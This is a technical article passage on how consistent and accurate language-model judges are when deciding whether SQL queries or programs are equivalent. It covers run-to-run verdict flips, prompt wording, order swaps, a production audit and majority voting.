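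Some providers let users set a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but this doesn't help when the scores vary. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini as a judge in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector. The judge's scores changed between runs even with temperature zero and a fixed seed. The researchers point out that OpenAI doesn't guarantee identical outputs with those settings.

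In 2024, Atil and colleagues ran five models repeatedly on eight tasks with settings that should have made them deterministic. Ayyagari reports that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

### From one token to another verdict

Rounding differences are tiny, so they change a token only when the top two scores are almost tied. That can happen only once in a one-word reply, but a model that reasons before answering may write thousands of tokens, any of which could be a near-tie. If rounding changed one token in 10,000, a one-word verdict would almost never vary, but a chain of 2,000 tokens would contain at least one change 18% of the time (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰).

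Most such changes are harmless, such as "both queries" instead of "the two queries". But each token the model generates depends on the ones before it, so an early change in substance can affect everything that follows.

The COUNT bug shows how. One of the prompts that Zeng and colleagues used tells the model to make up a small database, work out what each query returns on it, and then adjust the database and try again. Suppose a judge does this for the nested and grouped warehouse queries but stops after one database. The probabilities below are invented:

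| First database the model makes up | Probability | Results of the two queries | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every part has shipments before day 10 | 40% | Same | "Equivalent" (wrong) |
| One part has quantity 0 and no shipments | 30% | Different | "Not equivalent" (right) |
| One part has quantity 0 and only a late shipment | 30% | Different | "Not equivalent" (right) |

The verdict depends on which database the model starts with, and that choice may depend on a single token. The reasoning after that point could be flawless in every row. This judge is clearly able to get the pair right, and it does so on 60% of sampled runs.

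Verdicts on some pairs change between runs because the prompt doesn't give the judge enough information to decide. Ayyagari had judges score answers in two-part conversations but showed them each part alone, so some second questions, such as a request to revise the previous answer, made little sense. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, scores on the second part varied about twice as much between runs as scores on the first. An equivalence prompt that omits the rule on capitalization could have a similar effect.

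A long reply can also be cut off before it gives a verdict. In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, this happened to about 24% of Gemini's replies, which exceeded the limit of 4,096 tokens. Ayyagari thinks the model had got stuck repeating itself, probably because the test allowed it very little hidden reasoning. Requiring a fixed format with a field for the verdict almost eliminated the failures. Anyone who runs a judge repeatedly has to decide how to count such replies, since treating a missing verdict as "not equivalent" would make the judge look less stable and more likely to reject.

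### Fixed settings and changing models

Some models don't let users set the temperature to zero. Sun and colleagues ran eight of their nine judges at temperature zero, but couldn't do so with o4-mini. Its verdicts can therefore vary because of random sampling, the server or both, and repeated runs alone can't separate the two causes.

The model itself may also change. Providers often offer a model under an alias, a general name that they can later point to a newer version. Specifying a dated version, known as pinning, prevents this until the provider withdraws that version. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one disappeared from the platform during the study. A provider can also change the hardware or software that runs a model without changing the version it reports.

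Updating a judge model can change both what it prefers and how consistent its verdicts are between runs. Ayyagari compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as judges of ten chatbots on the same prompts. The two versions ranked about five of the 45 pairs of chatbots differently. Two runs of Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on 5.2% of individual comparisons, compared with 3.6% for Sonnet 4.6.

Ten runs made in one afternoon can't reveal this kind of change, because they all use the same version. It becomes a problem when someone compares scores from different months. The Microsoft team changed judges during its project, moving from a March 2023 version of GPT-4 to a June 2023 one and later to GPT-4o. If the text-to-SQL system's score had gone up over that time, part of the rise could have come from the change of judges.

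### How often verdicts on equivalence change

Sun and colleagues measured how often a model changes its verdict on whether the same two programs are equivalent. They formed 15 pairs of programs from each of 60 problems in PolyHuman, their set of contest solutions, and asked o4-mini about each of the 900 pairs three times with the same settings. The three verdicts were not all the same for 162 pairs (18%).

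When three yes-or-no verdicts on a pair are not unanimous, they split two to one. The odd one out differs from both of the others, so two of the three possible comparisons between runs show a disagreement. The verdicts were not unanimous for 18% of the pairs, so across all the pairs, two runs disagreed 18% × 2/3 = 12% of the time.

The same result follows from probabilities. Let p be the chance that the judge answers "equivalent" for a given pair, and suppose that runs are independent. Then:

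- two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p)
- three runs are not unanimous with probability 1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p)

The first is two-thirds of the second for every value of p, so the ratio also holds when both are averaged over pairs with different values of p. The counting argument holds even if the runs are not independent.

Someone who judges the 900 pairs twice should thus expect about 108 verdicts to change. If the pairs were independent, the 95% margin of error on the 18% would be about 2.5 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 15 pairs for each problem reuse the same nine programs. The researchers also ran the test mainly to collect errors for analysis, and they stopped when new errors all fit existing categories. The 18% applies to one 2025 model on contest code and may be quite different for SQL or for a newer model.

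Three runs also miss many unstable pairs. How many more would show up in ten runs depends on how the instability is spread, and the 18% is compatible with very different patterns:

| Possible pattern | Two runs disagree | Three runs not unanimous | Ten runs not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge tosses a coin on 24% of pairs and never varies on the rest | 12% | 18% | 24% |
| The judge gives its less usual verdict 6.4% of the time on every pair | 12% | 18% | 48% |

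If runs are independent, ten runs of o4-mini would probably have disagreed on between a quarter and a half of the pairs, depending on how the instability is spread. At the low end, the judge would always repeat its verdict on three-quarters of the pairs. At the high end, the verdict on any pair could change between runs, but a single verdict would usually match the one the judge gives most often.

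Independence is an assumption here, since runs sent at the same time might share a batch or a machine. *Knowing When to Stop* (Anavi, Aisenberg and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for it from a related task. They had GPT-4.1 write SQL for 127 questions, 100 times each, and used a program to check whether each query returned the expected table. The correlation in correctness between successive runs was between −0.03 and 0.02 on their three datasets, and the correlations two and three runs apart were also close to zero. A judge could behave differently, though, because their model was writing queries rather than judging them.

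Zeng and colleagues describe their stability measure as more important than accuracy, precision and recall, but they publish no figure for it, even in their appendices. Their system does use agreement between runs. If the default three runs don't agree, it can extend to five and take a majority vote. They also drew some of the 14 difficult pairs in their development set from cases where verdicts had varied.

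A stability figure for their whole system would have overstated the model's stability anyway, because the initial text comparison settles many pairs before the model is called. On the Dataverse set, that comparison alone recognized 31 of the 56 equivalent pairs. Those verdicts cannot vary, and those pairs are presumably the easiest.

### How often other judges change their minds

The most detailed measurements of instability come from a different task, judging which of two chatbot answers is better. Ayyagari tested four judges on this task, using Google's cloud platform at temperature zero. Each comparison gave the judge a user's request, an answer from a fixed older model and an answer from one of ten newer models, and the judge picked the better answer or a tie. The requests came from two standard benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, which gave 5,000 and 8,050 comparisons. Ayyagari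 ran every comparison ten times with the same two answers.

Ayyagari's main measure, the flip rate, is the chance that two runs of the same comparison give different verdicts. The table lists flip rates beside the o4-mini result. The three-run figures for the preference judges are 1.5 times their flip rates, and the ten-run figures for the Claude judges are their flip rates divided by another rate that Ayyagari reports.

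| Judge | Task | Two runs disagree | Three runs not unanimous | Ten runs not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Program equivalence | 12% | 18% | 24% to 48% (estimate) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Preference, Arena-Hard | 4.9% | 7.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Preference, AlpacaEval 2 | 5.3% | 7.9% | 13.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Preference, Arena-Hard | 0.13% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Preference, AlpacaEval 2 | 0.24% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
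| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Preference, Arena-Hard | 5.2% | 7.7% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Preference, AlpacaEval 2 | 9.7% | 14.6% | 24.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Preference, Arena-Hard | 3.6% | 5.4% | 9.0% |

On each benchmark, the least stable judge's flip rate is about 40 times that of the most stable one, so a temperature setting of zero is a poor guide to how repeatable a judge will be. Haiku is nearly deterministic, while Sonnet 4.5 changes its verdict at least once in ten runs on almost a quarter of the AlpacaEval comparisons.

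Some of that difference may come from caching, in which providers sometimes store a reply and return it when the same prompt arrives again. Ayyagari did nothing to prevent this, and it would make a judge look more stable than it is. Haiku's verdicts occasionally changed, so the platform can't have returned stored replies every time, but it might have done so more often for Haiku than for the others. Caching can only hide variation, so the true flip rates are at least as high as the measured ones.

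On the comparisons where Gemini changed its verdict at least once in ten runs, about 40% of pairs of runs disagreed. Any judge would score high on this measure, because it leaves out every comparison on which all the runs agreed. If nine runs give one verdict and one gives another, nine of the 45 pairs disagree, so the rate is at least 20% for any comparison where the verdict varied. With an even split, it is 56%. Haiku's rate was 34% on the Arena-Hard comparisons where its verdict varied, but there were only about 19 of these in 5,000.

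The 40% figure shows that most of Gemini's unstable comparisons had more than one dissenting run. On Arena-Hard, only about a quarter of them had a single dissenting verdict, and half split seven to three or more evenly. For comparisons split that evenly, a single run is a poor guide to the judge's usual verdict.

Judges that give scores vary too. Dalerci and colleagues ran their GPT-4o mini judge ten times on samples of 200 items, scoring qualities such as whether a summary was faithful to its source. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of an item's scores across runs averaged 0.04 to 0.05, depending on the quality. Suppose an item passes if it scores above 0.5, and its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. An item averaging 0.7 would almost never fail, but one averaging 0.52 would fail about a third of the time. The instability rate therefore depends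 on how many items score near the threshold, as well as on how much the scores vary.

### Why published rates are hard to compare

Studies differ first in how many times they run the judge. Suppose a study reports that eight runs agreed on 91% of items. On the remaining 9%, there may have been one dissenting run each time, in which case two runs disagree 2.3% of the time overall. If instead every split was four to four, they disagree 5.1% of the time. With n runs and two possible verdicts, the share of items that are not unanimous has to be multiplied by

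- 2/n if each split has a single dissenting run
- n/(2(n − 1)) if each split is even (for an even number of runs)

to give the chance that two runs disagree. Only with two or three runs does the unanimity figure settle the matter. A study that reports the chance of disagreement between two runs avoids the problem, because that chance doesn't systematically grow with the number of runs.

The instability rate also depends on which verdicts a judge can give. Ayyagari's judges could declare a tie, and a change from a win to a tie counted as a flip. An equivalence judge's final verdict is yes or no, but a judge that uses Microsoft's longer scale could move between "minor difference" and "significant difference" without changing that verdict. Its instability rate would depend on whether those moves counted as flips.

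The same judge can disagree with itself much more often on some material than on other material. In a pilot test, Ayyagari had Haiku compare answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and its lighter version on 80 Arena-Hard prompts. Two runs disagreed 2.9% of the time, 22 times as often as in the main test on the same benchmark. In the main test, Haiku compared each newer model with a March 2023 version of GPT-4, so one answer was probably much better more often. The required reply format also differed between the tests, so the closeness of the answers may not explain the whole difference.

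A test set full of obvious pairs will therefore make an equivalence judge look stable. Two queries that read different tables are easy to tell apart, but the verdict on a pair like the COUNT bug depends on whether the judge considers a particular case. To measure its judge's stability, a team should run it repeatedly on pairs from its own system. The 12% for o4-mini and the 4.9% for Gemini differ in model, task, temperature and difficulty, so they can't show whether equivalence is harder to judge consistently than preference.

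### Deterministic serving

People who run their own models can now remove the variation that comes from batching. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published replacement routines for the main operations in which a model adds up many numbers. These routines split each sum the same way whatever the batch size. LMSYS built on them to add a deterministic mode to SGLang that September. When the scores are always the same, temperature zero gives the same reply every time. A fixed seed can then make random sampling repeatable too, because the same random draws are applied to the same probabilities.

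A routine that always splits a sum the same way is somewhat slower, because ordinary routines change the split to suit the batch size. This probably matters little to a team grading a few thousand queries overnight, but it matters more to a company that serves millions of users, most of whom would never notice a slightly different reply.

Customers of a hosted model can't install these routines, so they depend on the provider to offer a deterministic mode. Even a team with its own server gets the same results only while the rest of its setup stays the same, because a new software version or a different type of graphics processor may add the numbers in another order.

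A deterministic judge makes it easier to find out why a score changed. If a text-to-SQL system's score rises after an update, a deterministic judge can't have caused the rise by giving different verdicts on identical pairs. Someone who disputes a grade can also rerun the judge and see exactly the reasoning that produced it.

None of this makes the verdict more likely to be right. In the invented COUNT bug example, the judge is right on 60% of sampled runs, but its most likely opening is the ordinary warehouse, which leads to the wrong verdict. If the three openings start with different tokens, the judge always chooses that one at temperature zero, so it wrongly answers "equivalent" every time.

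Temperature zero would also turn a judge that was right on most runs into one that was right on all of them if the most likely opening were one of the revealing databases. Running the deterministic judge again doesn't show which has happened. Anavi and colleagues' consistency measure has the same limitation, because it counts a question on which the model writes wrong SQL in all 100 runs as 100% consistent.

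Making the judge deterministic also removes a useful warning. When verdicts vary between runs, the user learns that the pair is a close call for this judge and may deserve a second look. A deterministic judge repeats its verdict ten times out of ten, whether the pair contains the COUNT bug or differs only in spacing, so rerunning it doesn't show which pairs are close calls.

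## How much does the wording of the prompt change the verdict?

A deterministic judge is certain to repeat its verdict only if it gets exactly the same prompt, and prompts rarely stay the same for long. Someone adds a semicolon, pastes the two queries in the other order, or writes a new rule after a complaint. An extra semicolon leaves the question unchanged, so if the verdict changes, the judge was wrong either before or after. Telling the judge that the database contains no NULLs changes the question, so a good judge should sometimes change its verdict.

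### Changes that should not matter

Singh and Bedathur found that adding one semicolon or changing capitalization could significantly change the output. They mention this among the difficulties of their project, but don't report how often it happened or how often the verdict changed rather than just the explanation around it.

The rate at which rewording changes verdicts needs a baseline, because verdicts also change when the prompt doesn't. Two identical runs of o4-mini disagreed on 12% of program pairs. If a semicolon in the prompt appeared to change 12% of that model's verdicts, the differences would probably be run-to-run variation.

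Renaming the variables in a program should not change the verdict either. Li and colleagues tested 17 models on EquiBench. The models averaged 67.3% accuracy on pairs of contest solutions written in different ways, and 67.0% on pairs where a tool had also renamed the variables. This suggests that renaming has little effect on average accuracy. But the two sets contain different programs, and the averages can be similar even if renaming changes many individual verdicts.

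Software testers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. The tester doesn't know the right output but does know a rule for how the output should respond to a change in the input. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes a review of 1,024 papers that found 191 such rules for language tasks, for example that paraphrasing the input should leave the output the same. The researchers ran 36 of the rules on three models, in about 560,000 tests, with mixed results. The method suits equivalence judgments because it doesn't need correct labels, which are slow to produce. Zhao and colleagues say that even experienced SQL experts need about ten minutes to label one pair.

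### Swapping the two queries

Whether two queries are equivalent doesn't depend on which comes first, so anyone can test a judge without knowing the right answer by swapping the queries and asking again. When the two verdicts differ, one is wrong. If swapping changes the verdict on 10% of pairs, at least 5% of all verdicts, counting both orders, are wrong.

To separate the effect of order from ordinary variation between runs, let p be the chance that the judge answers "equivalent" when A comes first, and q the chance when B comes first. If runs are independent:

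- two runs in opposite orders disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)
- two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), which average p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

If a judge answers "equivalent" with probability p in one order and q in the other, runs in opposite orders disagree more often than runs in the same order do on average. The difference is (p − q)², which is zero only if order has no effect. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, runs in opposite orders disagree 42% of the time and runs in the same order 33% of the time, a difference of 0.3², or 9 percentage points. A deterministic judge never disagrees with itself in the same order, so any change after a swap is due to order. Swapping can therefore reveal some close calls that rerunning a deterministic judge would miss.

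There seems to be no published measurement of how prompt wording changes the verdict for SQL queries or programs. The nearest one uses English sentences. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini whether the sentences in each of 1,725 pairs were semantically equivalent, then asked again with the sentences swapped. They report F1, which combines the share of accepted pairs that are equivalent with the share of equivalent pairs that the model accepts.

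| Judge | Solved examples in the prompt | F1, original order | F1, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The differences are small and might be ordinary variation, since there was no repeat run in the original order to compare them with. F1 can also stay the same while many individual verdicts change. If a judge accepts 60 of 100 equivalent pairs in each order, the two sets of 60 may be identical, or they may share only 20 pairs, in which case 80 verdicts changed.

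Order had a larger effect when the models had to pick the better of two long answers. GPT-4o mini's F1 fell from 0.56 to 0.51. Guan and colleagues think longer inputs make models more sensitive to order, which would be a problem for judging SQL, where a query can fill a page. But the tasks also differed in other ways, so length may not explain the larger effect.

The swap test might also help people choose between prompts. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) used GPT-4-turbo to write ten paraphrases of a prompt for comparing two texts. The paraphrases gave different results even though they meant the same thing. Judges that were less affected by order also tended to agree more with humans, so a team without labelled pairs could try several wordings and prefer the one whose verdicts change least often after a swap. The team would have to check that the judge isn't giving the same answer every time.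 Code Llama 7B, for example, accepted nearly all of the student queries, so it would pass a swap test on them almost perfectly.

For practical equivalence, swapping the two queries may rightly change the verdict. For example, a grader may accept an extra column but reject a missing one. If the machine-written query has one more column than the reference, swapping the two turns the extra column into a missing one.

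### Changes that alter the question

Zeng and colleagues give the following pair, shown here with small changes, as an example of equivalent queries:

```sql
SELECT name, CASE WHEN active = 1 THEN 'current' ELSE 'former' END
FROM staff;

SELECT name, 'current' FROM staff WHERE active = 1
UNION ALL
SELECT name, 'former' FROM staff WHERE active = 0;
```

If every row has a 1 or a 0 in the `active` column, the queries return the same results. If a person's value is NULL, the `CASE` query lists them as "former" and the other query leaves them out, because NULL is equal to neither 1 nor 0. A judge is therefore right to reject the pair when the prompt doesn't mention NULLs and to accept it when the prompt rules them out.

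Zhao and colleagues added a sentence to their prompt for practical equivalence saying that the database contains no NULLs. But models don't always follow the rules they are given. Zhao and colleagues also told their judges that text comparisons were case-sensitive, and GPT-3.5 often ignored this.

Column order, row order and number formats raise the same problem. In *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026), a study of questions about Chicago crime data, a model judged 676 query results that did not exactly match the reference, and accepted 459. Its stated reasons included an extra or missing column, a different row order, and weekday names in place of the numbers 0 to 6. Row order can't have been the only difference in any of these cases, because the exact comparison already ignored it. Nobody checked the model's decisions by hand, and many have no right answer until somebody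 decides whether, for example, a missing column matters.

People sometimes edit the queries before giving them to the judge. For some of Microsoft's business queries, Zeng and colleagues considered replacing the list of selected columns with an asterisk so that the judge would focus on joins and filters. They call this "brutal" and advise against it for benchmarks because it hides real differences. For example, the judge could not detect that a query returned the wrong column, however the prompt was worded.

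A model can also take a word in the prompt in a sense that the user didn't intend. Programmers call two pieces of code that do the same job "clones", but the term also has a narrow sense that covers only identical code. *From Bias To Improved Prompts* (2025) found that models tended to apply the narrow sense, rejecting pairs that differed only in variable names, the order of operations or the choice of data structure. The models may have reasoned correctly about these pairs but used a different definition of "clone" from the user's.

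### Miniature and Mull

Much of the work on prompts has tried to make judges more accurate by telling them how to reason. For semantic equivalence, Zhao and colleagues devised a prompt called Miniature and Mull, which has the model look for a counterexample. On the COUNT bug pair, it could go like this:

1. The model makes up a small database. Part 4 has a quantity of 2 and two shipments before day 10.
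2. It works out what each query returns. The nested query counts two shipments, which matches the quantity, so it returns part 4. The grouped query also returns part 4.
3. Because the results match, the model alters the database. It deletes both shipments and sets the quantity to 0.
4. It works out the results again. The nested query returns part 4, but the grouped query returns nothing, so the model answers "not equivalent".

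If no change to the database produces a difference, the model answers "equivalent", although it has tried only a handful of databases. It can also get the results wrong, because it works them out in text instead of running the queries on a database system.

Zhao and colleagues compared this prompt with one whose only instruction was to reason step by step. They used 232 equivalent pairs from the Calcite optimizer and 180 non-equivalent pairs from the Spider benchmark. They ran each prompt at temperature zero, with and without five solved examples. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

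| Judge and prompt | Equivalent, no examples | Non-equivalent, no examples | Equivalent, five examples | Non-equivalent, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 53% | 63% | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, Miniature and Mull | 85% | 67% | 87% | 47% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 81% | 85% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, Miniature and Mull | 84% | 86% | 89% | 85% |

These models are now obsolete, so the figures are of historical interest. GPT-3.5 improved by 32 points on equivalent pairs and by only 4 on non-equivalent pairs, which is odd because a method designed to find differences should mainly help on the non-equivalent ones. With the step-by-step prompt, it had rejected almost half of the equivalent pairs. Perhaps seeing two queries return the same result on a concrete database stopped it from rejecting them just because they looked different.

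GPT-3.5 still judged a third of the non-equivalent pairs to be equivalent. An imaginary test depends on the model's ability to carry it out, and GPT-3.5 often got the results wrong for the small databases it made up. It also overlooked the effect of removing duplicates, and confused the average of a column called `capacity` with a separate column called `avg_capacity`.

GPT-4o gained little from the new prompt. Without examples, the model correctly judged about seven more of the 232 equivalent pairs and two more of the 180 non-equivalent ones.

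### Solved examples and query plans

Adding the five solved examples lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on non-equivalent pairs from 67% to 47% with Miniature and Mull and from 63% to 46% with the step-by-step prompt. With both classes weighted equally, the step-by-step prompt with examples scored 49%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. Three of the five examples were equivalent pairs, which might have biased the model toward answering "equivalent", but nobody tested a different mix.

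Singh and Bedathur saw the opposite effect in the same model family, with solved examples making GPT-3.5 less likely to judge a pair equivalent. They gave it two equivalent and two non-equivalent examples, with explanations written by GPT-4. On their own pairs from Spider, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 15.3% to 56.6% on non-equivalent pairs and fell from 94.8% to 80.0% on equivalent pairs.

They also tried a step-by-step prompt and a two-stage prompt, in which the model explains each query separately before comparing them. The table averages accuracy on equivalent and non-equivalent pairs.

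| Prompt | GPT-3.5, Spider pairs | GPT-3.5, student queries | GPT-4, Spider pairs | GPT-4, student queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 55% | 55% | 77% | 58% |
| Step by step | 60% | 62% | 79% | 52% |
| Two-stage | 56% | 61% | 74% | 55% |
| Four solved examples | 68% | 59% | 80% | 58% |

On the student queries, the step-by-step prompt was the best of the four for GPT-3.5 and the worst for GPT-4. A team that chose its prompt by testing on GPT-3.5 and kept it after upgrading to GPT-4 could easily have gotten worse verdicts than with the basic prompt.

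The smaller models' accuracy varied far more with the prompt than GPT-4's. On the 232 Calcite pairs, all of them equivalent, Code Llama 13B was right 99.1% of the time with the basic prompt and 33.6% with the step-by-step one, so at least 152 of its verdicts changed. Some of the new replies may have given no clear verdict, because the Code Llama models often repeated lines or contradicted themselves, and the researchers had a category for replies they couldn't classify. GPT-4 stayed between 65% and 69% on the same pairs whatever the prompt.

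Singh and Bedathur also added each query's logical plan to the prompt. A logical plan lists the operations a database would perform, such as reading a table, filtering its rows and joining it to another. It removes some differences in how people write SQL. For the COUNT bug, it would show that one query groups the shipments before joining them to the parts. On the Spider pairs, plans helped with every kind of prompt except the one with solved examples, and they helped Code Llama 7B most. The team couldn't afford to repeat the experiment on the student queries, which are more complicated and might have benefited more from plans.

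On EquiBench's 2,400 program pairs, prompting made hardly any difference. Li and colleagues tried four solved examples, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and both together. The table gives each judge's accuracy with the basic prompt, then the change in percentage points with each of the others:

| Judge | Accuracy, basic prompt | Change with four examples | Change with step by step | Change with both |
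|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 71.5% | 0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | +1.5 | −2.5 | −2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.0% | +1.9 | −1.7 | −2.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.2% | +1.3 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

The largest gain is 1.9 points and the largest loss is 2.5. The changes may be small partly because the basic prompt already defined equivalence for each kind of program, which left less confusion to clear up. o1-mini also reasons before answering by default, so asking it to do so adds little. These results are closer to GPT-4o's small gains from Miniature and Mull than to GPT-3.5's large one.

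### Microsoft's redesigned pipeline

Zeng and colleagues adopted Miniature and Mull in their revised judge. Because GPT-4o had trouble with subqueries, they also added a step that rewrites these as left joins before the comparison. The revised judge accepted 95% of the equivalent pairs in their synthetic test set, up from 61.25%, but rejected 83.75% of the non-equivalent pairs, down from 90%.

Out of 80 pairs of each kind, the pipeline got 27 more equivalent pairs right and five more non-equivalent pairs wrong. The result doesn't show how much of the net improvement came from the prompt, because the rewriting changed at the same time. Running the pipeline with only the new prompt, and again with only the rewriting, would have shown how much each contributed.

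The rewriting may have settled some of the 27 extra pairs without GPT-4o, because the pipeline first compares the text of the rewritten queries and returns "equivalent" if they match.

This shortcut is risky because Kim introduced the COUNT bug by turning a subquery into a join. A left join avoids Kim's mistake, but only if the rewrite counts the right column and handles duplicates properly. Otherwise, the rewrite could turn two queries that aren't equivalent into identical text, and the pipeline would accept them without calling the model. Zeng and colleagues warn that rewriting can make some cases worse, and suggest using it carefully.

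### An audit of a production judge

The most informative test of prompt wording is in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026), which studied a judge that decided whether an SQL query was faithful to a question in English. The judge had no reference query to compare it with, so the results may not carry over to judging equivalence.

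The judge was the last stage of a system that makes test questions for a telecom company's customer database. One model writes a question, and three others each write SQL for it. If at least two of the queries return the same result, or if the models agree after a debate, the question goes to the judge. The judge, GPT-4o mini, is given the schema, the question, the query and the first ten rows of the result. It answers "faithful", "minor issue" or "unfaithful", and Liu and colleagues count a minor issue as faithful. The system had accepted 1,482 questions about a table with 604,146 rows and 43 columns.

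The audit began when analysts noticed that the judge was rejecting reasonable queries for reasons that proved wrong when checked. Two of the researchers labelled 234 queries, most of which the judge had flagged as unfaithful, and found 192 faithful and 42 unfaithful. The judge had flagged 148 (77%) of the 192 faithful queries, and its agreement with the labels was barely above chance (kappa 0.04). An independent annotator relabelled all 234 queries and agreed with the researchers on 95.7% of them.

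A kappa of 0.04 describes a sample chosen to contain the judge's doubtful decisions. On 200 queries picked at random, its kappa was 0.42.

Most of the wrong flags came from a rule the judge made up. One column holds each customer's grade, and its valid values are A, B, C, D, E ("other"), z ("not provided") and NULL. When E, z or NULL appeared among the ten rows, the judge treated only A to D as valid and flagged the query for including invalid grades, even though nothing in the question excluded those customers.

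The researchers attributed 98 of the 148 wrong flags to this error, which they call grade hallucination. That count is somewhat uncertain because the second coder identified only 68% of the same cases and was GPT-4o mini, the model under audit. The paper, however, describes the second coder as a different model from any of the judges.

Liu and colleagues then tried four changes to the prompt. One asked for step-by-step reasoning. Another added a rubric that defined "unfaithful" and told the judge not to make up requirements. A third removed the ten rows. The last told the judge to be conservative and flag only queries that violated a requirement it could point to in the question. In the table, over-flagging is the share of faithful queries that the judge flagged, and under-flagging is the share of unfaithful queries that it passed.

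| Prompt | Kappa | Over-flagging | Under-flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 | 77% | 14% |
| Step by step | 0.32 | 4% | 71% |
| Rubric | 0.33 | 11% | 58% |
| No result rows | 0.37 | 7% | 60% |
| Conservative | 0.23 | 7% | 74% |

All four changes fixed most of the over-flagging but made the judge miss most of the bad queries. Removing the rows and instructing the judge to be conservative each corrected 93 of the 98 grade errors. The judge was poor at telling good queries from bad, and it had originally caught most of the bad ones only because it flagged almost everything, including 77% of the good ones.

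Accuracy overstates how well the best prompt works. Without the result rows, the judge's accuracy on the 234 queries rose from 34% to about 84%, but a judge that called every query faithful would have scored 82%.

The comparison also favours the new prompts because the researchers chose many of these queries after the judge had flagged them under the original prompt. Almost any change that altered the judge's verdicts would therefore have reduced over-flagging on this set. Testing whether the new prompts help in ordinary use would require running them on the 200 random queries, where the original prompt did much better.

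### The same changes with stronger models

Replacing the model helped much more than rewriting the prompt. With the original prompt, Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, reached a kappa of 0.72 on the 234 queries, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.71. Liu and colleagues then repeated the prompt changes with both, except that they don't report the conservative prompt for Qwen:

| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
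|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Step by step | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Rubric | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| No result rows | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Conservative | 0.23 | – | 0.73 |

They conclude from overlapping confidence intervals that the stronger models are stable under changes of prompt. But the models judged the same 234 queries with every prompt, so comparing the verdicts query by query would detect smaller differences than comparing separate intervals. Opus's kappa ranges from 0.64 to 0.79 depending on the prompt, which could matter to someone choosing one. Still, both models scored far higher with their worst prompts than GPT-4o mini did with its best.

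Removing the result rows was the best change for GPT-4o mini but gave the other two models their lowest scores. The two stronger models apparently made some use of the rows, which misled GPT-4o mini.

The audit also compares Qwen's verdicts under each new prompt with those under the original, and the kappas range from 0.81 to 0.87. If Qwen flagged about a sixth of the queries each time, roughly 4% to 5% of its verdicts changed. Although the audit used temperature zero, some of these changes may have been ordinary variation between runs, because it doesn't report rerunning the same prompt.

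More information in the prompt didn't always help either. Liu and colleagues tested the judges on benchmark questions with expert-written SQL, with and without fuller descriptions of the tables. For a financial database with column names such as "A3", the descriptions cut GPT-5.4 mini's over-flagging from 17.0% to 11.3%. In every case the descriptions corrected, the judge had flagged the query for not proving that some value existed in the database. On four databases with ordinary English column names, the descriptions raised GPT-4o mini's over-flagging from 11.0% to 15.9% but lowered that of GPT-5.4 mini and Opus. The researchers recommend adding descriptions only when the column names are hard to understand, and rechecking the judge against human labels whenever the schema or model changes.

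## What does running the judge several times achieve?

If a judge's verdict can change from one run to the next, an obvious remedy is to run it several times and take the majority vote. Researchers first tried this on questions with short answers, such as sums. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models answer each question many times with random sampling, then kept the most common answer, ignoring the reasoning. They called this self-consistency. With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM-540B scored 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 56.5% for a single reply without sampling.

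The method suits maths problems because correct chains of reasoning agree on the answer more often than faulty ones do. If a model gets the right number on 30% of runs and each wrong number on at most 10%, the right number gets the most votes even though most runs are wrong.

An equivalence verdict has only two possible values, so all the wrong runs give the same answer, and a majority vote is right only if more than half of the runs are right. PaLM's gain was indeed smaller on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, where its score rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. But the two sets differ in other ways too, and the model had less room to improve on StrategyQA.

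For voting to help, the runs must also be able to differ. A deterministic judge gives the same verdict 40 times, so 39 of the calls are wasted. *Rating Roulette* (2025) compared judges' ratings with human ones and found that the majority of three sampled runs was more accurate than the average single sampled run. Turning sampling off made the judges consistent but less accurate.

### Three runs, then five

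Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft built a version of voting into their SQL judge. They run the judge three times on each pair and accept the verdict if all three runs agree. Otherwise they mark the pair as unstable, and the system can call the judge two more times. Their pseudocode then takes the majority of all five verdicts.

Stopping when the first three runs agree always gives the same verdict as making all five calls, because the last two can't change the majority. If the first three disagree, the system makes the other two calls.

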